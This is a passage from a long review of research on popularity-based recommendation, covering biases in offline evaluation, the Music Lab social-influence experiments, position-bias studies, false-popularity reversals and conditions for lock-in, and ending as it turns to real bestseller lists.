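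This qualifies the 2018 result. The two findings are compatible, because a few of the sixteen methods can change places without altering the general order. But the tests also differed in how they treated familiar songs. In 2020, the researchers set aside a random fifth of all the Deezer answers for testing before they built the training data, so songs that people already knew kept their normal share of the possible hits. In 2018, the lists skipped the familiar songs used for training, while every unfamiliar song stayed in the test. If famous songs have already reached most of their fans, the 2018 design would put popularity at a greater disadvantage. It is also closer to how a service recommends new songs. The finding that popularity does worse than random therefore seems less secure than the finding that offline tests can overstate its performance. The LaunchCast songs all had at least 500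 ratings before the study began, so they provide no evidence about very obscure music.

A well-known item collects more dislikes as well as more likes, so counting both is not an easy remedy. In the example, song A has 35 recorded dislikes and song B has 4. Mena-Maldonado and colleagues found that popularity was close to the best possible single list when they counted recorded hits, but among the worst when they counted recorded dislikes. With random ratings, the two measures largely agreed. The count of recorded dislikes was much more misleading than the count of recorded hits, and nearly reversed the true order of the methods.

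Researchers can also simulate a complete set of preferences instead of hiring listeners. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) describes simulations that score a popularity ranking, random lists and a perfect recommender twice, once on held-out observations and once on the simulated true preferences. The results depend on how realistic the simulated preferences are, and realistic ones are hard to produce. When the simulated data matched how popularity and user activity vary in MovieLens-1M, they matched the similarities between films less well.

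### Correcting the test

Most researchers have no random ratings, so several have tried to correct the accuracy measure instead. Steck (2010), in *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random*, showed that some measures, including recall, remain unbiased under mild assumptions. Recall is the share of the items a user likes that appear at the top of the list. Steck and Xin (2010), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, explain that ordinary recall is unbiased if the ratings of liked items are missing at random and other ratings are missing more often, whether or not at random.

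That assumption fails if fans of a famous film are more likely to leave a rating than fans of an obscure one. Steck and Xin therefore let the chance of recording a fan's rating rise with the film's true number of fans, raised to a power γ. To compensate, each hit gets a weight proportional to

1 / N^(γ/(γ+1)),

where N is the film's number of recorded top ratings. Compare a film with 10,000 such ratings to one with 100. If γ is 0, a hit on either counts the same, which is ordinary recall. If γ is 1, a hit on the obscure film counts ten times as much, on the assumption that the famous film has only ten times as many fans and not a hundred times. As γ grows without limit, the obscure film's advantage approaches a factor of 100.

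A bestseller list did surprisingly well on about 100 million Netflix ratings with γ at 0. It did rather poorly at the other extreme, where a film with a single top rating gets as much total weight as a film with thousands. Steck and Xin consider that extreme unrealistic, since noise or a few fake ratings could change the result. They could not learn the right value of γ from the ratings, so they used a range of values to see how much the results depended on it.

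Bellogín and colleagues tried the measure with γ set to 1 and were not satisfied. Popularity remained the second-best method in most of their tests, but random lists came first in one test on listening records from the music site Last.fm. They saw no clear grounds for choosing one value of γ over another.

They propose correcting the test data, either by testing within bands of similar popularity or by hiding the same number of ratings for every item. The second correction hid 118 ratings for each of 1,703 films on MovieLens-1M. A film then gains nothing from having more ratings, and the expected score of a single list depends on its films' share of positive ratings, which in effect makes the average rating the standard. Popular MovieLens films have a somewhat higher share of positive ratings, so popularity kept a small advantage over random lists when the test hid one favourite at a time.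 On Last.fm, where every recorded preference was positive, it had no advantage. A personalised method that relies on popularity but also uses other patterns of taste stayed in first place on MovieLens, so the correction can distinguish such a method from a plain popularity list.

With this correction, more than half of the MovieLens films drop out of the test because they have too few ratings. The correction also doesn't recover true accuracy in general. It would score song B by the 60% of its ten listeners who like it, which is right if they are a fair sample but badly wrong if they are devoted fans of the genre.

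A measure that heavily rewards obscure items may also overcorrect, favouring recommendations that people do not want. In *Item popularity and recommendation accuracy*, Steck (2011) tested a measure with a gradually adjustable tilt towards less popular items, and included a user study. The results suggested that users appreciate only a small tilt, if any, although the MovieLens users who were asked which films they wanted to watch were less keen on the popular ones.

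## Showing download counts and sorting by them: the Music Lab experiment

Stored ratings, even reweighted ones, cannot show whether a popularity list changes what people choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this on their own music website, Music Lab. They wanted to explain why experienced professionals routinely fail to predict which songs, books and films will be hits, even though hits do many times better than the average work, which suggests that they are plainly superior.

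### Eight histories for the same songs

The site offered 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers drew the bands at random from the paying members of another site where musicians posted their work, and dropped any that toured widely or already had a large following. A student radio DJ and the music editor of a teenage website recognised none of the final songs or bands. Visitors picked a song from a menu of titles and band names, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it free. Unlike the workers who rated randomly assigned Deezer tracks, visitors chose which songs to hear. They could listen to as many as they liked, but half heard no more than one.

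Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers. The Music Lab site randomly assigned each visitor to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, the menu showed only titles and band names. In the social influence condition, it also showed how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Download counts started at zero in every world, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. Each world had about 700 people, and the independent condition had about 1,400.

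The researchers ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid of three columns and sixteen rows, in a new random order for each person. In experiment 2, 7,192 people saw the songs in a single column. People in the eight worlds saw the column sorted from most to least downloaded, while people in the independent condition saw it in random order and without download counts.

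Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter to explain why the experiment needed several worlds. Eight publishers rejected the first book. Its later success may have been partly luck, or the publishers may have missed a book that had what readers wanted. Sales figures cannot settle the question, because the book came out only once and any winner looks deserving afterwards. Rerunning history several times would show whether the book succeeded every time or only in some reruns. The experiment's eight worlds are small reruns of this kind, with the same songs, the same starting point and interchangeable audiences.

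Some variation between worlds would appear even without social influence, since two groups of 700 people never have exactly the same tastes. To measure it, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large as the others, split it into random halves 1,000 times, and compared the halves. Any variation between worlds beyond that between the halves comes from people seeing what others had downloaded.

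*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) gives the download counts for "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky. In experiment 1, visitors to the eight worlds downloaded the song 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 times. The independent group downloaded it 44 times, or about 22 times per 700 people. If the worlds had differed only in who happened to visit, nearly all the counts would have been between about 14 and 33, but three of the eight fell outside that range. Someone who saw only the fourth world would have thought the song four times as popular as someone who saw only the second would have.

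### Inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured a song's success by its market share, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of these shares. For unpredictability, they took each song's share in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

uᵢ = the mean of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k,

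where mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j. A song with shares of 1%, 2% and 6% in three worlds has differences of 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, so its unpredictability is 3.3 points. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ across the songs, and it is zero only if every song has the same share everywhere.

The Gini coefficients below come from Salganik and Watts. The values of U are rounded from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data.

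| Condition | Menu | Counts | Gini coefficient | U, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, independent | Grid, random order | Hidden | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1, eight worlds | Grid, random order | Shown | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2, independent | Column, random order | Hidden | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| Experiment 2, eight worlds | Column, sorted by downloads | Shown | 0.45 to 0.56 | 1.3 |

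In both experiments, the worlds with counts were more unequal and less predictable than the independent condition, and the differences were statistically significant. Every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than the most unequal world in experiment 1. In experiment 2, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 1.3 percentage points, which is about three-fifths of the average song's share. The rise in unpredictability from experiment 1 to experiment 2 is less certain (p ≈ 0.06).

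Salganik and colleagues used a song's share in the independent condition as their measure of its quality. Salganik and Watts later called this measure appeal, because what people choose on their own is not necessarily what is best. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but in the words of the 2006 paper, "almost any other result is possible". Success was not purely random, since a song's average success over all eight worlds was closely related to its appeal. Luck mattered most near the top, where songs of similar appeal could end up with very different shares, so hits were harder to predict than failures. Rank varied most for songs in the middle.

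Downloads by independent visitors are an imperfect measure of a song's quality because visitors chose which songs to hear by their titles. Krumme and colleagues found almost no relation between how often independent visitors in experiment 2 clicked on a song and how often those who heard it downloaded it (R² = 0.012). Some of the "best" songs may therefore have ranked highly because of a good title. This does not affect the comparison between worlds, since the titles were the same in each, but it weakens any conclusion that the worlds promoted or buried good music.

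Salganik and Watts point out a paradox in the results. Download counts show visitors what others chose, which can help them choose among 48 unknown songs. But once visitors use the counts, their own downloads no longer reflect only their own taste, so later visitors learn less from the counts.

### What changed between the experiments

Experiment 1 isolates the effect of showing download counts, because the songs were in random order whether or not counts were shown. Showing them raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.24 to about 0.34. Visitors who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was currently most downloaded, compared with about 7% for a song of average popularity. They had to identify the most downloaded song by its count, since it could be anywhere on the grid.

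Experiment 2 cleanly tests the combined effect of showing download counts and sorting by them. The chance of listening to the leading song rose to almost 50%, compared with about 5% for a song in the middle of the ranking. But no group saw a list sorted by downloads with the counts hidden, or a randomly ordered column with the counts shown. Without at least one of these groups, we can't tell how much of the change came from the position effect and how much from the counts.

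Comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of sorting, because the researchers also changed the menu from a grid to a column when they began sorting it. The layout seems to matter by itself. In the independent condition, which had neither counts nor sorting, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.24 to 0.19 between the experiments. Salganik and Watts attribute the fall to the column, which spread listening more evenly across the songs. If so, the rise from about 0.34 to 0.50 between the two sets of worlds may understate the effect of sorting. But a column could also strengthen the effect of position once the same songs stay at the top.

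The two experiments also drew visitors from different parts of the Bolt site, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. Among independent visitors, the share of listens that ended in a download rose from 29% to 39%. The researchers doubt that these differences had much effect on their findings, and the songs' average ranks in the two sets of worlds agreed closely (correlation 0.93). Still, visitors were randomly assigned only within each experiment, not between the two.

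Salganik and colleagues interpret the sorted list as stronger social influence. But a visitor who starts at the top and works down would add to the leading song's downloads even without knowing or caring that the order reflects popularity.

### Sorting with the counts hidden

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested sorting on its own. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to look through a list of 100 science stories and recommend those that seemed important. Nobody saw how many recommendations a story had received or learned how the list was ordered. The researchers excluded people who recommended more than 20 stories, which suggested they were not trying. The remaining 1,518 participants made about nine recommendations each.

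Lerman and Hogg compared five ways of ordering stories. One was random for each person, which they used to measure each story's appeal. Two were fixed, one the reverse of the other. The popularity order put the stories with the most recommendations first, and the activity order put the most recently recommended story first. They ran the popularity and activity orders twice each, as parallel worlds.

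A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. The counts were hidden, so social influence cannot explain this. Under the popularity order, the list almost stopped changing after about 50 people, because the leaders had the best places and collected recommendations faster than the stories below them. Inequality was large under this order, as it was under the fixed orders. For the most appealing quarter of the stories, the researchers could not detect any correlation between the totals in the two popularity worlds. That comparison covers only 25 stories and two groups of about 200 people, so there may have been a weak correlation. Even so, the experiment shows that sorting by popularity can entrench early leaders even when the counts are hidden.

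Under the activity order, a single recommendation takes any story to the top, however few it had before, and the next recommendation for another story moves it down again, so an old lead gives no lasting advantage. The totals followed appeal more closely than under the popularity order and agreed better between worlds, and inequality was only slightly greater than under random order.

The popularity order still had an advantage for readers. Lerman and Hogg measured the share of the first 20 places that went to the most appealing fifth of stories. For most people, this share was at least 40% in the popularity order and less than 40% in the activity order. A random order would give about 20%. A site that wants to show visitors something good today might reasonably prefer the popularity order, even though its counts are a worse guide to which stories people like.

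### Adding the numbers back

In a follow-up, Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, showed the number of earlier recommendations beside each story. They did this with the fixed order and the activity order, and compared the results with groups who saw the same orders without numbers. To separate the influences, they estimated the chance that a person recommends story s at position p as

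rₛ × vₚ,

where rₛ is the chance that someone who looks at the story recommends it, and vₚ is the chance that someone looks at that position. They set v at the top of the list to 1 and estimated the other values from people who saw the stories in random order without counts. If a story has r = 0.2 and sits where half as many people look, 10% of participants should recommend it. If 15% do so when the count is visible, the extra 5 points are attributed to the count.

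Hogg and Lerman then divided the range of displayed counts into four equal parts. Relative to the model's prediction, stories in the top part received about twice as many recommendations as those in the bottom part. The corresponding ratio was about 3 for appeal, comparing the top and bottom quarters of stories, and about 4 for position. They concluded that the displayed count matters about half as much as content or position.

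The ranking of the three influences seems more trustworthy than the exact ratios. Only 165 of about 81,000 observations fell in the top part of the range of counts, while 76,110 fell in the bottom part. The researchers also used real counts instead of assigning them at random. If the model underestimated a story's appeal, that story would have both a larger count and more recommendations than expected, and the calculation would attribute the extra recommendations to the count. The researchers did not test the counts in a list sorted by popularity, where the largest count is always at the top.

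Showing the numbers made the totals more unequal under both orders but had no significant effect on how well the totals matched appeal. Under the activity order, the correlation between recommendations and appeal was 0.77 without the numbers and 0.79 with them. Under the fixed order, it was 0.45 without them and 0.34 with them. People who saw the numbers spent about 20% less time on the task, which Hogg and Lerman count as a gain in efficiency.

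The fixed order also shows that results can be predictable without being fair. When the researchers split the people who saw it without numbers into two groups, the groups' totals had a correlation of 0.87. The same stories did best in both groups, largely because they were in the same good positions.

*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) reports a third experiment, which kept one layout throughout. The researchers recruited 1,621 people through Google advertisements. Each person chose one of ten science stories from a column, read it and decided whether to recommend it. Some saw bars showing how many recommendations each story had relative to the leader. The researchers ran four worlds for each of four arrangements, two of which sorted the stories by conversion rate, the share of a story's readers who recommended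 it.

| Order | Bars | Gini coefficient | Leading story's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | Shown | 0.57 | 50% |
| Conversion rate | Shown | 0.52 | 35% |
| Conversion rate | Hidden | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | Hidden | 0.35 | 19% |

Adding the bars to the conversion-rate list raised the Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.52. Keeping the bars but sorting by number of recommendations raised it to 0.57. The change of order had a clearer effect on unpredictability, which rose significantly. A different story won in each of the four worlds sorted this way, and two of the winners had low conversion rates. On the conversion-rate list with bars, two stories with similarly high rates shared the four wins.

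Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that social influence need not make a market unpredictable, and that whether it does depends on the measure used to rank the list. However, their conversion-rate list pooled readers' decisions from all the worlds, so every world had the same order at any given moment, which made the worlds more likely to agree. A real service has only one history from which to estimate conversion rates. Each world also had only about a hundred people, and with so few recommendations some inequality will appear by chance.

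### Does the count affect the listening or the liking?

Krumme and colleagues treat each choice in the Music Lab as two steps. First, a visitor picks a song to hear, and the model makes the chance of picking song i proportional to

Vᵢ × (αAᵢ + Dᵢ).

Here Vᵢ is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, Aᵢ is the appeal of its title, measured by its share of listens in the independent condition, and Dᵢ is its current download count. The constant α determines how many downloads it takes to match the appeal of a title. The visitor then downloads the song with a probability that depends only on the song. Each download raises Dᵢ by one, and the next visitor sees the new count.

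The best fit was α = 900 for experiment 1 and α = 200 for experiment 2. Spread over 48 songs, these values make an average title worth about 19 downloads in experiment 1's grid but only about 4 in experiment 2's sorted column. In experiment 2, a song therefore needed only a handful of early downloads for its count to matter more than its title. Markets simulated with these values had average Gini coefficients of 0.40 for experiment 1 and 0.52 for experiment 2, close to the actual 0.35 and 0.51. Since Krumme and colleagues chose α to match these outcomes, the agreement shows that a two-step process could have produced the results, but other processes might fit as well.

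Extending the model's run from about 2,500 listens, as in the experiment, to 100,000 reduced unpredictability in the simulated experiment 2 only from 1.2 to 0.83 percentage points. Without social influence, unpredictability almost disappeared. More listeners would therefore settle the ranking only if people chose independently of the counts. Better songs did gain ground in the longer simulation, and downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51, so popularity ranking can improve the average choice even though the winner still depends partly on luck.

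Krumme and colleagues conclude that other people's downloads influenced which songs visitors tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Part of their evidence is that they found no relation between clicks and later downloads among visitors who saw no counts. This cannot show whether seeing a count changes the decision to download. Salganik's figures provide a more direct check. In experiment 1, 30.2% of listens in the eight worlds ended in a download, against 29.3% in the independent condition. In experiment 2, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. These small differences support the conclusion, though an average can hide opposite effects on popular and unpopular songs.

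The experiments with science stories gave conflicting results on this point. In Hogg and Lerman's study, people who opened a story's full text recommended it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. The increase also appeared when the researchers compared each story with itself, so it did not occur only because people opened better stories. Abeliuk and colleagues found no sign that position or social influence changed the share of readers who recommended a story, but they had only about 160 readers per story and could have missed a moderate effect. The tasks also differed from the Music Lab's, where people downloading a song only had to decide whether to keep it. Hogg and Lerman asked people to recommend important stories, and a large count may reasonably affect someone's view of what others find important.

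### Other listeners and other products

Teenagers may follow the crowd more than adults do, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with different people. They emailed 13,546 participants in an earlier, unrelated study, and 2,930 people took part. The new participants were older, more international and mostly male. They listened to about twice as many songs as the visitors in experiment 2, but downloaded after only 17% of listens, compared with 40%.

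Showing download counts and sorting by them again increased inequality to about the same level as in experiment 2, although inequality in the independent condition was higher this time, at 0.27 instead of 0.19. Unpredictability was again greater than among independent visitors, but it seemed lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect that people who try more songs are less likely to overlook a good one. However, the replication had only two social influence worlds to compare, so its estimate of unpredictability is rough.

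Some songs ranked differently with the new audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. Across all songs, average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.52.

*An experimental study of the generation of inequality and unpredictability* reports a similar pattern in an artificial market for academic papers. When readers could see accurate download counts, they concentrated their downloads on fewer papers, and the most popular paper differed between identical copies of the market. They also rated papers more highly, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and is best treated as a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

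Salganik and Watts also asked how well one market's results predict another's. They started from a forecast that gives every song the same share and measured how much additional information reduced the error. Knowing what independent visitors chose in experiment 2 reduced the error in predicting a world from the same experiment by only 16%. In the replication, the reduction was 38%. Using the final chart from a world in the other experiment reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. They call these figures suggestive, since the experiment was not designed to test forecasting and the two audiences had different tastes. But the other audience's independent choices predicted results better than its charts did, which suggests that sorting and visible counts had removed some of the information about taste that the downloads would otherwise have carried.

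## Reversing the download counts in the same song market

The download counts in the first Music Lab experiments were true, so a song with a high count usually had real admirers. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran the market again with false counts to test the effect of unearned popularity. They asked whether the counts would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false and comes true because people act on it.

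### One swap, then honest counting

The experiment had 12,207 participants and offered 48 songs in a single column, sorted by downloads. After a set-up phase with true counts, the researchers continued the market in three separate worlds. They left one alone and reversed the ranking in the other two by swapping the songs' download counts. The top song, with 128 downloads, swapped counts and positions with the last song, which had 9. The second song swapped with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs.

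The researchers altered the counts only once. After that, each real download added one to the displayed count, so visitors could restore the old order by downloading the songs that earlier visitors had preferred. All three worlds started with the same set of numbers, so the false charts looked no more lopsided than the true one. But each song's count and position changed together, as in the earlier sorted market, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

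| | Unchanged world | Reversed worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of projected final rank with rank before the swap | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Rank correlation of popularity with appeal | 0.82 | 0.40 and 0.45 |
| Total downloads | 2,898 | 2,197 and 2,160 |
| Average rating, in stars | 2.71 | 2.64 and 2.60 |

The first correlation in the reversed worlds would have been −1 if the false order had lasted unchanged, and close to 0.84 if the songs had fully recovered. It was 0.16, so the old order had mostly disappeared, but the false order had not replaced it.

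Salganik and Watts conclude that the prophecy came true for most individual songs but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. They projected that the song in first place before the swap would return to first, while the second-place song, which the swap had moved to 47th, would reach only 20th in one reversed world and 23rd in the other.

The leading song's new position may have helped it. Krumme and colleagues found that when the earlier column menu was in random order, visitors were more likely than average to try the songs at the top and the very last song. The swap put the leading song last and the second song just above it. This may explain part of the difference between the two songs, though nobody seems to have tested it.

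### Why visitors downloaded less

Visitors to the reversed worlds downloaded about a quarter fewer songs. One likely reason is that the false charts led them to try weaker songs, as the two-step model of the earlier data would predict. Suppose listeners download good songs half the time and weak songs a quarter of the time. If 70 of every 100 listens go to good songs, the 100 listens produce 42.5 downloads. If a false chart sends 70 to weak songs instead, they produce 32.5, which is 24% fewer. Visitors may also have given up sooner after a disappointing song or two. The totals don't show how much each effect contributed.

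The average ratings differed by only about a tenth of a star, but they are poor evidence on whether false popularity changed anyone's opinion of a given song. People rated songs they had chosen to hear, so the averages cover different mixes of songs. Hearing more weak songs should lower the average in the reversed worlds, but a large download count might make people rate those songs more generously, and the two effects could partly cancel.

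### What the projections assume

The rankings in both reversed worlds had not yet stabilized when the experiment ended, so Salganik and Watts estimated the final ranks by extending the songs' download trends in straight lines. Suppose a good song is shown with 9 downloads and gains 5 more for every 100 visitors, while the false leader is shown with 128 and gains 3. The gap of 119 shrinks by 2 for every 100 visitors, so at these rates the good song needs about 6,000 visitors to catch up.

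On a sorted list, though, the trend should change. As the good song passes others, its better place and higher count will probably help it gain faster, and the false leader will slow down once it loses the top place. A straight-line projection may then understate the recovery. It could also overstate it if the song climbs quickly past weak competitors and then stalls below better-placed songs that are nearly as good. The early effects of the swap are therefore much more certain than a final position of 20th or 23rd.

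### The case for self-correction

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that false leads like these usually disappear. He defines the better of two options as the one that at least half of people choose when they have no popularity information, or when the two are equally popular. A popular but worse option attracts some people who would otherwise have chosen the better one, while others choose the better one anyway. If enough people do so, the worse option's share of all choices falls, which weakens its influence on the next people, and its share falls further.

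For the worse option to stay ahead permanently, its lead must at some point reproduce itself:

chance that the next person chooses it ≥ share of earlier people who chose it,

while that share is above one half. Van de Rijt gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by accident 95% of the first group choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. With two groups of equal size, A's overall share is now 75%, so fewer than half of the third group choose it.

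The example can be written as a formula. If a is the share who would choose A on their own, x is A's current share and w is the weight people give to the crowd, then the chance that the next person chooses A is

(1 − w) × a + w × x.

If w is less than 1, this equals x only when x = a. Under this simple rule, the worse option eventually loses its lead even when social influence is strong, but this can take a very long time because each new choice changes a large tally only slightly. If 95 of the first 100 people choose A and w is one half, A's expected share drops below 50% after about 520 choices in all. If w is 0.9, it takes about 390,000. Van de Rijt acknowledges that correction may be slow enough that someone who manipulates the counts can profit in the meantime.

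He then looked at six sets of earlier experiments that had made a worse or equally good option look popular. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, participants said which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person had answered correctly. Another study asked people to guess which of two urns a ball had come from after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of people guessed wrong, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. Most people in the urn study followed the majority, but the share who guessed wrong was smaller than the share of wrong guesses they had seen, so the majority would shrink.

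### Two ways to judge the reversed worlds

The same reanalysis covers the reversed song charts. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the less appealing song ahead. The more appealing song's share of the pair's downloads then grew in all 20 pairs in both worlds. Among the second half of participants, the original leader received 75 downloads to the false leader's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

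This is consistent with the finding that most songs experienced self-fulfilling prophecies, because the two analyses use different standards. Salganik and Watts ask whether a song did worse than it would have done without the swap, while Van de Rijt asks whether the better song in each pair was catching up with the worse one. Many of the pairs were very unequal, such as the former second song and the former 47th. The second song could easily overtake its partner and still finish 20th, well behind songs it would have beaten without the swap. That is still a large loss for a musician, or for a listener choosing from the top ten.

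Van de Rijt also distinguishes popularity that exaggerates a real difference in quality from popularity that puts two options in the wrong order. He accepts that the Music Lab's counts exaggerated differences but disputes that they permanently reversed them. He points out that the experiment's measure of unpredictability is based on each song's market share, which can vary a lot between worlds even if the order of the songs is the same.

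To see whether the order was improving in the original markets, which showed true download counts, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how well each half's ranking matched the songs' appeal. In the eight worlds with songs in random order, the average rank correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78. His benchmark, based on samples of independent visitors' downloads, reached 0.79 in the second half. In the eight worlds sorted by downloads, the average rose only from about 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, and in one of them the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46.

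Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete. That is fair for the random-order worlds, but in the sorted worlds, which ranked songs by popularity, the correction was still some way short of complete. The remaining gap may be a little smaller than it looks, because the benchmark samples came from the same downloads that defined appeal, which raises the samples' correlation with appeal.

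### Running the process for longer

All these studies stopped before the choices had settled, so van de Rijt ran a larger experiment on Mechanical Turk with 5,068 participants. They answered seven two-option questions on topics such as wallpaper, modern art, music and environmental proposals. He chose pairs that were hard to decide between, to give social influence a good chance of changing people's choices. Without popularity information, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less-liked option.

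In the main condition, each option appeared with a count and a bar. The less-liked option started with 100 to 138 invented choices and the other with 7 to 9, so the less-liked option began with about 93% of the total. Real choices were then added to these counts.

About half of the first 100 participants chose the less-liked option, and fewer of the next 100 did. By the end, the better-liked option had a majority in all seven cases. Over the whole run, a false lead of more than ten to one raised the less-liked option's average share by about two percentage points, from 36.9% among participants who saw no counts to 38.8%.

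But both options were always on the screen, in random positions, so the less popular one was never hard to find. In a smaller condition with about 550 observations, van de Rijt restricted what people could see. For each participant, the system randomly picked two earlier ones from a pool that included the invented participants, and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the system recorded that option automatically.

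If x is the worse option's current share and c is the chance that someone offered both options chooses the worse one, its expected share of the next choices is

x² + 2x(1 − x)c.

The first term covers people offered only the worse option, and the second covers people offered both. Their sum is larger than x exactly when c is above one half. At the start, with x at 0.93, only about 13% of people were offered both, so the lopsided count could persist and keep influencing those few.

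On two of the seven questions, choices locked in on the worse option. When people could choose, they picked the less-liked election candidate 54% of the time and the less-liked environmental proposal 55%, compared with 40% and 31% in the control group. For the other five questions, c was between 35% and 43%, so the false lead should shrink, but slowly. With c at 40%, an option with a 93% share gets about 92% of the next choices. Van de Rijt concludes that lasting mistakes come mainly from limits on what people can find, and much less from a wish to follow the crowd.

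### When a sorted list locks in

A popularity ranking falls between these two conditions, because people can reach the lower items but are less likely to look at them. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, measured this for a list of two. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose the better of two answers, shown in random order, to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. Workers chose the top answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% when a label falsely called it the most popular.

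In their model, a fraction p of people choose the top answer regardless of quality, and the rest compare the two. (Some people also choose at random, but this does not affect the condition below.) Let s be the share of those comparing who prefer the better answer. A popularity ranking is certain to put that answer first eventually only if

s > 1 / (2(1 − p)).

The estimate of p with the label was 0.21, which makes the threshold about 63%. If 60% of careful readers prefer the better answer, the worse one still gets 53% of the votes while it is on top (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.4), so it can stay on top. If 70% prefer the better answer, the worse one gets only 45% and loses its lead. In simulations with similar values, the worse of two close answers was often still first after 20,000 votes. This happened more often when it had started with extra votes.

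More than one final order may then be possible, and chance decides which one occurs. In *Sequential choice and self-reinforcing rankings*, Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues (2022) give an example with two textbooks. Book A gets 70% of choices when it ranks first, book B gets 60% when it ranks first, and A gets 55% when they are tied. If both start with no choices, A has a 68% chance of ending up permanently ahead, and B has a 32% chance. The researchers also prove that the order of a longer list eventually stops changing if people see only the order and are more likely to choose an item than a lower-ranked one that is no better. The final order may not be the one that serves people best.

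The most recent attempt to reconcile the conflicting experiments includes van de Rijt among its researchers. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, look at what happens when one option barely overtakes another. They compare two quantities:

- M is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen as its share of earlier choices passes 50%.
- d is the better option's lead in the chance of being chosen when the two are equally popular.

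If M is greater than d, the worse option can lock in. With M at 0.2 and d at 0.1, it does so at least 13% of the time. Sorting by popularity creates such a jump because two items trade places the moment one overtakes the other. In the example of the two answers with a 60% preference, M is 0.21 and d is about 0.16, so lock-in is possible. With a 70% preference, d rises to about 0.32 and the better answer wins. For a sorted list of two, this condition is the same as the one from Burghardt and colleagues.

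Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments, including van de Rijt's. A less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, and for only 5 of the 26 where it did not. The main analysis estimated M from the same trials it used to check for lock-in, so it explains past results better than it predicts new ones. Van de Rijt found no lock-in when both options were visible because the jumps in his questions were too small to overcome the differences in appeal. Another of the experiments told people which political party supported a statement more but not by how much, so a tiny lead had the same effect as a huge one. Lock-in occurred for 19 of its 20 statements.

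These conditions concern two options, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that there is no general mathematical theory for many options when both counts and ranks matter. Van de Rijt suggests that a long list may help better songs recover, because neighbouring places get almost equal exposure and a song has to overtake only one neighbour at a time. This seems more plausible for a clearly superior song than for songs of similar appeal, whose order could depend on small differences in exposure. It also requires people to look far enough down the list. In a column of 48 songs, the last song was a short scroll away, but a song at the bottom of a catalogue of thousands would be much closer to van de Rijt's restricted condition, in which most people never saw the better option.

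## Bestseller lists and download charts in real markets

Music Lab visitors chose among 48 unknown songs that cost them nothing. In real markets people spend their own money. They have often heard about a product from reviews, advertising or friends before they see it on a chart, which should weaken the chart's effect. But they also have far more products to choose from, which should strengthen it. *Bestseller Lists and the Economics of Product Discovery* (Sorensen, 2017) gives a weekly average of more than 800 new books and more than 1,100 new apps for Apple's phones and tablets.

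Researchers cannot run parallel copies of a real market, so they have looked for accidents in how lists are compiled or persuaded businesses to change what some customers see.

### Novels left off the list by mistake

The *New York Times* hardcover fiction list had fifteen places. The newspaper compiled it by surveying nearly 4,000 bookshops and some wholesalers each week and extrapolating to the whole country, so it sometimes omitted a book that had outsold the one in fifteenth place. Sorensen (2006), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, compared the list with scanner data from most large booksellers and found 182 such omissions in 2001 and 2002, involving 109 books.

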